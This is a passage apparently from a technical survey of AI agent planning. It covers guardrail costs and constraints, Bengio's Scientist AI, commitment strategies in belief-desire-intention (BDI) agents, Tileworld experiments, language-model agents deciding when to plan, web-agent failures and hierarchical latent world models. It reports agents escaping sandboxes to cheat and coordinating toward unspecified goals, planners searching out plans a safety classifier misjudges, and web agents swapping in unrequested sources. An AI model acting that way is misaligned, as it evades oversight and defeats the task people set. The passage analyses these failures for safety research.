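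In the crate example this works at once, because adding pictures of crouching people to the training data removes the error. The comparison with law is less reassuring, because people and companies look for loopholes too. Laws still work reasonably well because courts and legislators can respond afterwards, and a guardrail inside the planner would need similar support from outside. Byrnes worries that researchers might learn how to build capable, self-interested agents before they learn how to make them care about people. He accepts that human kindness makes a solution likely, but it might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community.

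LeCun's design makes one kind of repair easier because, as Byrnes notes, its world model and critic are separate data structures whose roles the designers know. If researchers could interpret a trained critic well enough, they could check directly which plans it favours.

### Weighted costs and hard constraints

LeCun's descriptions leave open how strict a guardrail is. The 2022 paper adds weighted costs together, while one of his 2023 slides describes guardrail modules that "implement constraints" and another says that minimising costs "gives guarantees". With a weighted sum, the planner can accept a higher guardrail cost if other costs fall enough, which a strict constraint would not allow.

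Suppose pushing the crates gently takes 4 moves and has a 10 per cent chance of hurting someone, and the guardrail estimates this correctly. With a penalty of 100 for harm, the plan's total is 4 + 10 = 14, which is lower than the detour's 18 moves, so the robot pushes. With a penalty of 200 the total is 24, so the robot takes the detour, but it would push if the detour took 25 moves. With any finite penalty, saving enough moves can outweigh the risk.

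A hard constraint could instead exclude every plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm, even if the remaining plans require a long detour. If no plan meets the constraint, the designers face the feasibility problem that control engineers solve with terminal sets.

Both kinds of guardrail apply to predicted states, so they can fail when a prediction is wrong. The vehicle approaching a wall at speed 3 satisfies the constraint when it is 6 units away, exactly its stopping distance. But if the floor is wet and the first braking step has no effect, the vehicle moves 3 units and is still at speed 3, with 3 units left. The controller detects the error and replans, but no plan can now prevent the crash. A constraint that required 9 units would have allowed for one failed braking step.

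Control engineers can prove safety this way when they know how wrong the model can be. LeCun similarly allows an agent to plan for the worst case its world model predicts, which protects against the wet floor only if the model includes it as a possibility. A weighted cost may still allow a plan that the model correctly predicts will cause harm. A hard constraint rules such a plan out, but it gives no assurance about harm that the model fails to predict or the classifier fails to recognise.

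### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, would leave goals out of the system. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which has a world model but no actor and no cost of its own to minimise through action. One part generates theories that might explain the data. Another combines the theories' predictions to answer questions with probabilities. People could use the answers in research. The system could also act as a guardrail for a separate agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

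Keeping several theories could help with the crouching person. Suppose the system gives a weight of 0.9 to the theory that only upright figures are people and 0.1 to the theory that posture doesn't matter. The second theory predicts near-certain harm, so the combined estimate is about 0.1, and a limit of 0.01 blocks the plan. A classifier that used only the likelier theory would allow it. The method fails if no theory with enough weight predicts the danger. If the agent can also query the predictor many times during its search, it may find a plan that the predictor misjudges, as it did with the classifier. Scientist AI would have no reason to help the agent find such a plan, but the agent and anyone who used the predictor's answers would still have goals.

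Bengio and LeCun also give different explanations for the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September, Bengio wrote that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". He sees this as part of a longer history of AI systems behaving in unintended ways. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, Constantin reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026), citing an interview published on 1 October, Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). A leaky sandbox can explain how an agent got out, but not why it tried to. The agents also ran on language models, which LeCun doesn't consider objective-driven, so the incidents are weak evidence about his design.

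### What experiments could settle

Researchers could test Byrnes's claim about search directly by training a guardrail classifier, giving planners increasing amounts of computing time to search in a simulator for plans it accepts, and recording the actual harm. If Byrnes is right, harm should rise with search effort even though the classifier's accuracy on ordinary plans stays the same. Tests of learned world models have already measured a related gap between planning cost and progress on the task.

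Researchers could use the same simulator to test LeCun's step-by-step approach. After each failure, they would add the misjudged plan to the training data and run the planner again. The results would support LeCun's view if harm fell close to zero within a few rounds and stayed there in new buildings and with stronger planners. They would support Byrnes if each round only led the planner to a new mistake. Researchers could also count how often agents with and without a curiosity drive obtain access that their tasks don't require.

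A cost function that produced concern for people across many settings would answer Byrnes's challenge, but repeated failures would not prove that no such function exists. Sandbox tests also can't show how an agent would behave once it has abilities or opportunities it lacked in the sandbox. LeCun's comparison with aircraft assumes that early mistakes will hurt some people but leave everyone else able to correct them, and an experiment designed to be safe can't test that assumption.

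## Experiments on choosing goals and deciding when to replan

A guardrail inside the planner affects which plan the search selects. The agent also has to decide which goal to plan for and when to stop following its current plan and search again. Researchers have studied these decisions since the 1980s, first in simple simulated worlds and later in agents built on language models.

### Why an agent should commit to a plan

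In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an agent for a world that can change while the agent is thinking. Most planners of the time assumed that the world did not change while they planned, and decision theory assumed that an agent could work out the best option at every instant.

One way to decide when to replan is for the agent to treat an adopted plan as settled unless something important happens. This design belongs to the family of *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) architectures, named after the three kinds of data the agent stores. Beliefs describe the world, desires describe what the agent would like to bring about, and intentions are the goals and plans it has adopted.

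An adopted plan reduces thinking in two ways. If the coffee robot intends to be at the office by nine, it only has to work out how to get there, and it can ignore any option that would make it late. The plan can leave details open. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to buy a book but hasn't decided how to pay. Spending all her cash at lunch is compatible with that plan because she could use a credit card, but it would conflict with the plan if she had decided to pay cash.

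A *compatibility filter* removes options that conflict with existing plans. It must take much less computation than a full comparison, so it may wrongly reject compatible options or keep incompatible ones. An *override* works alongside it and lets certain conflicting options through. For example, the filter would reject a request to take a parcel to the basement before nine, while a fire alarm would trigger the override. Each conflicting option then leads to one of four results.

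| Does the override fire? | Would a full comparison change the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent changes its plan |
| Yes | No | The agent spends time and keeps its plan |
| No | No | The agent saves time |
| No | Yes | The agent misses a better plan |

An override that fires too easily produces many results of the second kind, and one that seldom fires produces many of the fourth. Under a later formal standard, an agent is optimal if it reconsiders exactly when doing so would change its intentions. No agent can follow this rule directly, because it would have to know the result of reconsidering before it reconsidered. Even reconsideration that improves the plan can do more harm than good if it takes too long.

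### When to drop an intention

In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a logical definition of commitment. An agent has a *persistent goal* if it believes the goal is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will give it up only after coming to believe that it has been achieved or never can be. They also defined a version that lets the agent drop the goal once it no longer believes the reason for it. For example, a robot driving to the office because Chris is waiting there for coffee may stop once it knows that Chris has met it in the corridor and taken the cup.

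Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991) distinguished three strategies:

- Under *blind commitment*, the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- Under *single-minded commitment*, it also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible.
- Under *open-minded commitment*, it keeps the intention until it believes it has achieved it or no longer has the goal.

If the office is locked for the day, a blindly committed robot keeps trying to deliver the coffee, while a single-minded one gives up. If the office is open but Chris cancels the order, the single-minded robot still delivers the coffee, because delivery is possible. The open-minded robot stops, provided that the cancellation removes the goal from its list. People who want to be able to cancel a task therefore need an agent with open-minded commitment, or an escape clause that covers cancellation.

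Open-minded commitment also makes the agent depend on whatever can edit its goals. If a faulty summary replaces "deliver coffee" with "clear the corridor", the agent drops the delivery. All three strategies also depend on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that wrongly concludes a door is locked may give up a task it could have finished.

The following loop combines the filter with rules for dropping an intention.

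```
repeat until someone stops the agent:
    update beliefs from the latest observation
    if the intention is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted:
        drop it
    list the options that the beliefs and desires suggest
    keep those that fit the current intention or trigger the override
    if any remain:
        compare them with each other and with the intention
        adopt the best
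    if the intention has no workable plan:
        make or repair one
    carry out the next step
```

This loop can change the plan while keeping the goal, or change the goal itself. The designer controls goal changes through the desires, the filter, the override and the conditions for dropping an intention.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable world, built to test how much commitment helps. The robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by putting tiles into holes. Objects appear and disappear while it works. Researchers can set how fast this happens and how the robot divides its time between thinking and acting. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy would depend heavily on the environment.

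*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares agents that reconsider their plans at different rates in a simplified version of Tileworld. A *bold* agent completes its current plan before it reconsiders (K = H in the receding-horizon loop), and a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity (K = 1). The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, while the cautious agent did better when the world changed quickly and planning was quick.

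A simplified calculation shows how the two factors interact. Suppose the agent always starts ten moves from the nearest hole. Each move takes one clock tick, and at each tick the hole has a fixed chance of vanishing. After filling a hole or giving up on it, the agent starts towards a new one. The bold agent plans once and makes all ten moves, even if the hole has gone. The cautious agent plans before every move. A single-minded agent plans once but gives up as soon as it sees that the hole has gone. The last three columns give the average number of holes filled in 1,000 ticks.

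| Time to make a plan | Chance that the hole vanishes, per tick | Bold | Single-minded | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tick | 1% | 81 | 86 | 45 |
| 1 tick | 10% | 29 | 46 | 13 |
| 0.1 tick | 1% | 89 | 94 | 86 |
| 0.1 tick | 10% | 34 | 53 | 45 |

When planning takes as long as a move, the cautious agent spends half its time planning and does worse than the bold agent in both the slow and the fast world. When planning is ten times faster, the cautious agent nearly matches the bold agent in the slow world and beats it in the fast one. The single-minded agent does best in every row, because checking the hole takes no time here and gives it all the information it needs. This calculation leaves out the advantage the cautious agent would gain if nearer holes sometimes appeared.

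Martha Pollack later repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, in which the agent also had to refuel, build stockpiles and choose between tiles of different shapes. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes runs with 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change. Each combination had 51 trials of 80,000 ticks, for 7,854 trials in all. The least committed agent interrupted its actions to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered until its plan was complete.

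The most committed agent scored higher on average than the other agent at every rate of change. The difference was small and not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates, and larger in between. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because the agent sometimes had time to complete every task. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

Pollack attributes the rise and fall to two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to do so, so filtering helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, and each missed opportunity matters more. She also found that, past a certain point, making an agent even more committed did not improve its performance, and making it even less committed did not reduce it.

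Pollack's committed agent never did worse than less committed ones, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent did when the world changed fast and planning took little time. The two studies used different versions of Tileworld and different forms of commitment, so their results don't directly conflict. Pollack calls Tileworld "highly artificial", and the rate of change at which commitment helps most there is a poor guide to the rate for a robot in an office. The experiments also measured points, which don't show whether an agent kept its goal for a good reason or by luck.

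### Agents that form new goals

The Tileworld agents chose among types of goal that their designers had built in. Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha (2010) studied what they called *goal-driven autonomy*, in which agents respond to surprises by forming new goals. The process has five steps, illustrated here with the coffee robot.

1. *Expectation.* The planner produces a plan and predicts the state after each step. The robot expects each move to take it one metre further along the corridor.
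2. *Discrepancy.* The agent compares the prediction with what it observes. The wheels have turned as planned, but the robot has moved only half a metre.
3. *Explanation.* The agent looks for a fact that would account for the difference, such as a leaking pipe that has made the floor wet.
4. *New goal.* The explanation triggers a goal, in this case to report the leak.
5. *Choice among goals.* The agent decides whether to report the leak now, finish the delivery first or ignore the leak.

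An agent using ordinary replanning would respond to the discrepancy by finding a new route to the office. With goal-driven autonomy, it could also decide that the office is no longer the best place to go. Molineaux and colleagues built this process into a program called ARTUE and tested it in a simulation for training naval officers. They reported that each component contributed to the program's performance.

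ARTUE forms new goals from rules that its designers write. Each rule has a condition, a type of goal and a number for its urgency, and the program pursues the most urgent goal. If the rule for leaks has an urgency of 5 and a coffee delivery has 3, the robot reports a leak before delivering the coffee, even though nobody gave it that goal that morning.

The simplest way for a designer to restrict this process is to give the robot a closed list of permitted goals, such as delivering, recharging and reporting a fault. The designer can also fix the order of urgency, so that no new goal displaces a safety goal, or require a person to approve each goal before the robot adopts it. The robot could still choose a permitted goal for a false reason, for example if it attributes its slipping wheels to a leak when someone has only spilled a drink. To guard against this, the designer could require a second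 piece of evidence, such as a humidity reading, before an explanation can trigger a goal.

A closed list can't handle events that the designer failed to foresee, so the robot may continue its task during an emergency that no rule covers. The list also restricts only top-level goals. A robot that isn't allowed to adopt "keep the charging bay for myself" as a goal can still block the bay as a step in a delivery plan if its planner permits that action. To prevent this, the designer has to restrict the planner as well, for instance with a hierarchical task network whose methods never block the bay.

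### What should trigger a new plan

An agent that keeps its goal still has to decide when to revise its plan. The table below shows how timing affects the trip past the crates. In each row, the robot starts with the same eight-metre plan, then takes the best detour from the point where it learns about the crates.

| Trigger | When the robot replans | Total moves |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted infeasibility, after a warning | before leaving | 14 |
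| Fixed interval, K = 4 | after 4 moves | 22 |
| Failed expectation | after the fifth move fails | 23 |
| Fixed interval, K = 8 | after 8 attempted moves | 26 |

Replanning at a fixed interval is the easiest trigger to build and doesn't require judging whether anything has gone wrong. But the agent replans needlessly when nothing has changed, and when something has, it keeps following the old plan until the next scheduled search. Frequent replanning also gives an agent with a moving horizon more chances to postpone a goal, as in the example of the agent that always waits.

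Replanning only when an expectation fails avoids those unnecessary searches, but the agent has to notice the failure. Noisy sensors can also trigger replanning by mistake. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a failure, a trip of 22 moves has about a 20 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two failed readings in a row makes false alarms much rarer but delays the response by one step.

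An agent can react earlier by predicting that the rest of its plan will fail. PLANEX, the program that monitored the robot Shakey's plans, did something similar by checking the conditions that the remaining steps relied on. The coffee robot could compare its battery charge with the charge it needs for the moves ahead and turn back before it runs out. This works only if the agent gets the information in time and its world model makes the right prediction from it.

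None of these checks detects a plan that still works but no longer serves its purpose. After someone takes the cup in the corridor, every move still succeeds as predicted and the route to the office stays open. To detect the problem, the robot has to store the reason for each subgoal and check that it still holds. The checks also miss a newly opened shortcut, which makes a better plan possible without violating any expectation.

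In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) use the term *plan drift* for a plan's loss of usefulness over time. They say a detailed list of moves gives clearer guidance than a general strategy but becomes outdated sooner. Plans also become outdated faster when the model is inaccurate or the environment is volatile. Plan drift differs from goal drift, in which the objective itself changes.

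### Repairing a plan or starting again

After a trigger fires, the agent can change part of the old plan or search for a new one. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler (1995) proved that modifying a plan is no easier than planning from scratch in the worst case, even though much of the old plan may still be usable. Modifying can be harder if the planner has to keep as much of the old plan as possible, because it must then also find the smallest change.

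In typical cases, repairing a plan can work better than replanning. In *Plan Stability: Replanning versus Plan Repair* (2006), Maria Fox, Alfonso Gerevini and colleagues measured the difference between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. In their tests, the repair program produced plans closer to the original than those of a planner that started again, and it could also produce them faster.

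Staying close to the original plan matters when other people rely on it. Suppose a robot has promised deliveries to Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan in that order, and the way to Ben's office closes for an hour. Moving Ben to the end makes the round 40 moves long and delays nobody else's delivery. A new search finds a round of 34 moves that starts with Dan and leaves Ana until last. This round is shorter, but it is worse if Ana is waiting. A planner that only minimises moves can't account for this, so the designer has to add a penalty for changing promises.

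Repair also makes human review easier. A supervisor who approved the first plan only has to check the part that changed. But a repaired plan can keep a subgoal that is no longer needed, which a new search from the objective would be unlikely to include.

### Training a language model to decide when to plan

Language-model agents must make the same decisions, although their plans are usually paragraphs of text with no fixed number of steps. One common method, ReAct, has the model reason before every action. Paglieri and colleagues tested whether reasoning this often is too much.

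Their formal model divides the agent's behaviour into three policies. The decision policy chooses whether to make a new plan, the planning policy writes it, and the acting policy chooses the next action based on the current plan. One language model implements all three. If it begins its reply with a plan, that plan replaces the old one. Otherwise, the agent keeps the old plan.

Let V(c, p) be the reward the agent can expect in situation c if it follows plan p. The advantage of planning is the average gain from a new plan:

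A_plan = E[ V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan) ].

The agent should plan only if this gain exceeds the cost, which has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The first two are penalties for the text that the model generates and for the delay. The third is a penalty for instability, such as switching back and forth between subgoals. Paglieri and colleagues write it as k · f · (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. With k = 1 and Q = 0.6, the instability penalty is 0.4 for planning at every step and 0.1 for planning at every fourth step. An expected gain of 0.3 would therefore justify planning at every fourth step but not at every step. The researchers used these quantities to explain why frequent planning might do harm, but did not calculate them during training.

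One test environment was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent has 17 possible actions and earns rewards for 22 achievements, such as making tools and finding food. It received a written description of its surroundings, up to 16 past observations and its latest plan. The models were versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The 8-billion-parameter model went through up to two stages of training. In the first, it imitated 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. The second stage was reinforcement learning on the game's rewards. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on the same actions with the plans removed.

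| Model and training | When it plans | Score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, no extra training | never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70 billion, no extra training | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70 billion, no extra training | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion, imitation only | never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8 billion, imitation only | model decides | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8 billion, reinforcement only | never | 0.274 | 505 |
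| 8 billion, reinforcement only | model decides | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8 billion, both stages | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8 billion, both stages | model decides | 0.387 | 1,714 |

For the untrained larger model, planning every four steps was best. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens and lost most of the gain. In the other environment, the agent had to find its way through a partly hidden network of points. The agent that planned at every step returned to the point it had just left more often than any other agent, which supports the idea that constant replanning makes behaviour unstable. The agent that never planned also backtracked often.

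The best interval varied between models. In the network task, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with no plan, or one plan at the start, than with frequent planning. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for the model to need plans. The Llama models date from 2024, so an interval of four steps is a poor guide to what a current frontier model would need.

The training results show that a model can learn when to plan, but not from reward alone. Without examples to imitate, the small model wrote many plans and scored worse than if it had never planned. Trained with both examples and reward, it outscored the best version of the model nearly nine times its size by only 0.008, but generated 85 per cent fewer tokens. The comparison favours the small model, since the large one had no practice at the game.

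Models told to plan "only when necessary" tended to plan either always or never. The formal objective subtracts a penalty for each token of planning, but early penalties for planning too often made agents stop planning altogether, so Paglieri and colleagues removed them. In a separate test with penalties of 0.001 and 0.005 per token, agents planned less often and more briefly, and their scores hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues think that a sufficiently trained model may absorb the planning into its weights. If so, a penalty meant to save computation would also remove the text that people could read and correct.

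The researchers had another language model, GPT-5 mini, judge the agent's plans from the game records. By its assessment, the fully trained agent completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps, compared with 16 per cent after imitation alone, and 41 per cent of its plan changes were justified, up from 35 per cent. The figures for justified changes are hard to interpret because the researchers describe them as the share of plans abandoned for good reason, but their question to the judge also counted a change as justified if the old plan was already complete. On either reading, a large share of plans ended without being completed or justifiably replaced. In one game, the agent had a sound plan to craft an item but failed because it had not checked that a furnace was within reach.

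People can also control the agent by writing its plan. When a person supplied the plans, the fully trained agent built a shelter and, after about 20 attempts, collected a diamond, which it never managed on its own. The versions without reinforcement learning followed such plans less reliably. Anyone who can edit the plan could redirect the agent in the same way, so secure control depends on restricting access to the plan.

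### Scoring plans, execution and recovery separately

A final score doesn't show whether an agent failed because it chose bad subgoals, carried out its subgoals badly or didn't recover from a mistake. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) measured the three separately on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and its opening hours. They tested GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all relatively small and inexpensive models.

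The agent first writes a list of subgoals. It then works through them with actions such as clicking a link or filling in a form. After each attempt, a language model judges whether the subgoal's intended result, its *postcondition*, now holds. If a subgoal fails repeatedly, the agent gets one chance to replan. It decides whether the old plan can be saved, then either continues from the last successful subgoal or starts again.

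To test execution separately from planning, Aghzal and colleagues gave the agents plans derived from human annotations. GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in 38.5 per cent of plans and the overall task in 36.4 per cent of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3 per cent. Since the subgoals were sound, the researchers conclude that execution was the main bottleneck.

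Many of GPT-5 nano's mistakes were failures to learn from what had just happened. About 34 per cent of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32 per cent of its attempts to open a URL directly led to pages that did not exist. In one example, the agent tried to make the same selection from a menu of amusement parks three times, clicking the menu between attempts, and failed each time. If the lower level doesn't detect that it is repeating itself, it is slower to send the report that would trigger a new plan.

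About 17 per cent of actions took place outside the website that the task called for, often after a web search. For example, an agent might look up a fact on Wikipedia when the user had asked for it from ESPN. The answer could be correct, but the agent would have replaced the requested source with one it found easier to use. When the model wrote out each action in full, 34 per cent of its actions were invalid. Having it choose from a numbered list reduced this to 2 per cent, but it tended to pick arbitrarily when it was unsure.

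The researchers also compared plans in ordinary English with plans in PDDL, a formal language in which each action has stated preconditions and effects. GPT-5 nano's English plans averaged 5.5 subgoals and its PDDL plans 4.4, compared with 3.0 in the human plans. In the English plans, 70.6 per cent of steps matched a step in the human plans, compared with 84.6 per cent in the PDDL plans. However, PDDL did not restrict which goals the model could form. The same model wrote both the plan and the definitions of its actions, and was told to make them consistent, so a consistent plan was not evidence that the website worked as the definitions described.

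One round of replanning substantially improved subgoal completion and overall success for GPT-5 nano, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little. By the time it replanned, the agent had explored the site and could choose subgoals that were possible there. Replanning also gives the agent a second set of attempts, which may explain some of the improvement.

The revised plans worked better but were less like the human ones. In PDDL, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2 to 14.5 per cent. The agent was told to list only the remaining steps if it continued the old plan, so steps it had already completed would count as missing. To tell whether it had forgotten part of the task, a reviewer would have to compare the original request with the completed steps and the new plan combined.

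Recovery also depends on the judge that decides whether a subgoal has succeeded. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 41, or 82 per cent. If errors were independent, the judge would be right about every subgoal in a three-subgoal plan only about 55 per cent of the time. When the judge marks a success as a failure, the agent revises a plan that was working. The opposite error is harder to correct, because the agent moves on to the next subgoal and nothing prompts it to go back.

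## Experiments with planners that use learned world models

A robot arm with a camera can plan by searching for movements whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal, whereas a web agent's plan is a list of subgoals in words. The arm's world model is a neural network trained on recordings of robots at work, because nobody can write equations for everything a gripper might touch. Researchers have tested such planners with one and two levels, and have measured how often a closer predicted match to the goal means real progress on the task.

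### Planning in a latent space

An *encoder*, itself a neural network, turns each camera image into a list of numbers called a *latent state*. The world model predicts how this state changes with each action. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) describes the usual loop:

```
z_goal ← encode(goal image)
repeat until the task is done or the time runs out:
    z ← encode(current image)
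    search for the actions a[0] … a[H−1] whose predicted
        final latent state is closest to z_goal
    carry out a[0] … a[K−1]
```

A person supplies the goal image, and the planner needs no rewards or task-specific training. Its cost function measures only the distance between the last predicted state and the goal. Some other planners, such as the one in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), learn to predict a reward for each step and a terminal value.

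### One round of the cross-entropy method

The search usually uses the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). It samples many random action sequences, keeps the few that score best, called elites, then samples again near them.

Suppose a robot's finger touches a block at position 0 and the block should end up at position 6. The plan is a single push. The world model predicts that a forward push moves the block by the length of the push and that a backward movement leaves it where it is. CEM first draws six candidate pushes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 4.

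| Push | Predicted position of the block | Distance to the goal | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 6 | no |
| −2 | 0 | 6 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | yes |

The three elites have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the next six pushes come from a narrower distribution around 4. After a few more rounds the samples gather near 6, and the planner carries out the push given by the final mean. If none of the first six pushes had gone forward, all of them would have scored 6 and the choice of elites would have been arbitrary. CEM can also narrow its search too early around a mediocre plan.

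Each candidate is a whole sequence of actions, and CEM keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for every number in it. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard configuration that draws 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds and keeps the 10 best from each round, so one plan takes 9,000 predictions. Spieler and Behnke start from actions suggested by a trained policy and improve them by following the gradient of the predicted reward. They report 15 model evaluations per step, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner they replaced.

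### Controllers that learned to set subgoals

Researchers trained two-level controllers before they tried two-level planning with learned world models. HIRO, which Ofir Nachum and colleagues published in 2018, has two policies and no world model. The upper policy sets a desired change in the robot's position every few steps, and the lower policy earns a reward for coming close to it. As the lower policy improves, old records of what followed a given subgoal become misleading, so HIRO replaces the subgoals in those records with ones that fit the recorded actions better. Director, from 2022, learns a world model from images and sets its subgoals in the latent space. THICK added a slower world model for the upper level, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) presents Director and THICK as early examples of hierarchical planning with learned models.

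All three learn from rewards for particular tasks. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025, needs only a goal image. Its encoder learned from video and its world model from recordings of robot arms. With a single level of planning, it could reach for and grasp objects in rooms that were not in its training recordings, but for longer tasks people had to give it intermediate images as subgoals.

### Two world models that share an encoder

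To produce these subgoals, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, added a second level of planning to V-JEPA 2-AC and to two planners for simulated tasks. The design resembles the layered world model that Yann LeCun, a member of the team, proposed in 2022.

The lower world model, F₁, predicts the result of one basic action, and the upper one, F₂, predicts the result of a macro-action. To train F₂ for the robot, Zhang and colleagues took recorded movements of up to four seconds and picked three moments in each as waypoints. An *action encoder* compresses everything the arm did between two waypoints into four numbers, which make up the macro-action. F₂ learns to predict the latent state at the next waypoint from the current state and the macro-action.

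The upper planner searches for macro-actions l₁ … l_H that minimise

E₂ = ‖ z_goal − F₂(l₁ … l_H; z) ‖.

The bars mean that the planner subtracts one list of numbers from the other and adds up the sizes of the differences. The best upper plan passes through a series of predicted latent states, and the nearest one becomes the subgoal, z_sub. The lower planner then searches for basic actions that minimise

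E₁ = ‖ z_sub − F₁(a₁ … a_h; z) ‖.

Both world models use the same latent space, so the lower planner can aim directly at the state the upper one predicted. On the robot, each level plans two of its own steps ahead and replans after every basic action. E₁ doesn't include the final goal, so the lower planner will work towards a poor subgoal as readily as a good one.

An unrestricted search could produce four numbers that don't correspond to any movement a robot can make. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues keep the last 4,096 macro-actions from training and start CEM from their mean and spread. They also cut off samples outside the middle 96 per cent of the recorded range.

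### Why a single level leaves the cup behind

To move a cup, the arm must often first move away from the cup's goal position. Suppose the arm is at position 0 on a line, the cup is at −4, and the goal image shows both at 3. The cost is the arm's distance from 3 plus the cup's distance from 3, which is 10 at the start. Each unit of movement takes one step, and so does grasping. With a horizon of six steps, the same horizon Zhang and colleagues gave the single-level planner on the robot, three plans compare as follows.

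| Plan | State after six steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still | arm at 0, cup at −4 | 10 |
| Go straight to 3 | arm at 3, cup at −4 | 7 |
| Fetch the cup | arm and cup at −3 | 12 |

The arm goes to 3 without the cup, because fetching the cup scores better only with a planning horizon of at least nine steps. Once the arm is at 3, the horizon must be at least twelve steps, because the cup is now farther away. The coffee robot that waited at the crates made the same mistake for the same reason. If reaching the cup is a subgoal, every step towards the cup lowers the cost.

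A longer horizon is a poor remedy on a real robot because the planner must search more action sequences and prediction errors accumulate. Zhang and colleagues measured these errors on recordings not used in training. The lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, but beyond 1.5 seconds, one step of the upper model was more accurate than a chain of predictions from the lower one.

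To test whether the missing subgoal explained the failure, they also gave the single-level planner a picture of the grasp as an intermediate goal. Its success rate rose from 0 to 80 per cent for both a cup and a box, so its world model could evidently predict the necessary movements well enough. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) gives a simulated example in which a planner that minimises plain latent distance stops near a wall, while one whose cost function reflects which states are reachable goes round it through a doorway.

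### Results on the robot and in simulation

The robot was a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper. Its world models learned from about 130 hours of recordings. In Push-T, a simulated task, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. The maze layouts did not appear in training, and in the hard mazes the goal was 13 to 16 cells away.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
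| Robot: pick up a cup and place it | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Robot: pick up a box and place it | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Robot: open or close a drawer | 10 of 35 (about 30%) | 25 of 35 (about 70%) |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Hard mazes | 44% | 83% |

The robot experiments had fewer independent cases than trials, because each arrangement of start and goal was tried five times. There were ten arrangements for each object and seven for the drawers. All five trials had the same outcome in every arrangement with one level, and in 21 of the 27 arrangements with two levels. The paper's 95 per cent interval for the cup, from 55 to 82 per cent, treats all 50 trials as independent and is therefore too narrow. Chance is still unlikely to explain the rise from no successful arrangements to seven that succeeded in at least four of their five trials.

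The hierarchy makes little difference on short tasks. On Push-T with a goal 25 steps away, single-level planning succeeded 84 per cent of the time and two-level planning 89 per cent. The gain in the mazes is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper reports success rates of 59 to 63 per cent for single-level planners on the hard mazes, instead of 44. That would reduce the gain from 39 percentage points to between 20 and 24.

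On Push-T at 75 steps, the two-level planner reached 61 per cent with 94 million parameters, while a single-level planner with 98 million reached 15 per cent, so a larger model does not explain the difference. Planning with two levels also took up to three times less computation according to the paper's abstract, and four times less according to its discussion of the mazes.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the robot's remaining failures to near misses and imprecise perception, such as errors in judging depth. They suspect that the subgoals are too coarse to guide precise movements. Two of the ten arrangements never succeeded with either object. The upper planner often found no valid plan when macro-actions had fewer than four numbers. When they had many more, it found plans whose subgoals the lower planner could reach only by taking a detour. A similar problem arose in ABSTRIPS, where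 some coarse plans had no detailed version.

### The same design on a smaller model

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added the same kind of upper level to LeWorldModel, a compact world model whose latent state has only 192 numbers. On Push-T, the plain two-level planner did worse than the original at every distance. The last column shows the results when they restricted the upper search to small variations on macro-actions from the training data.

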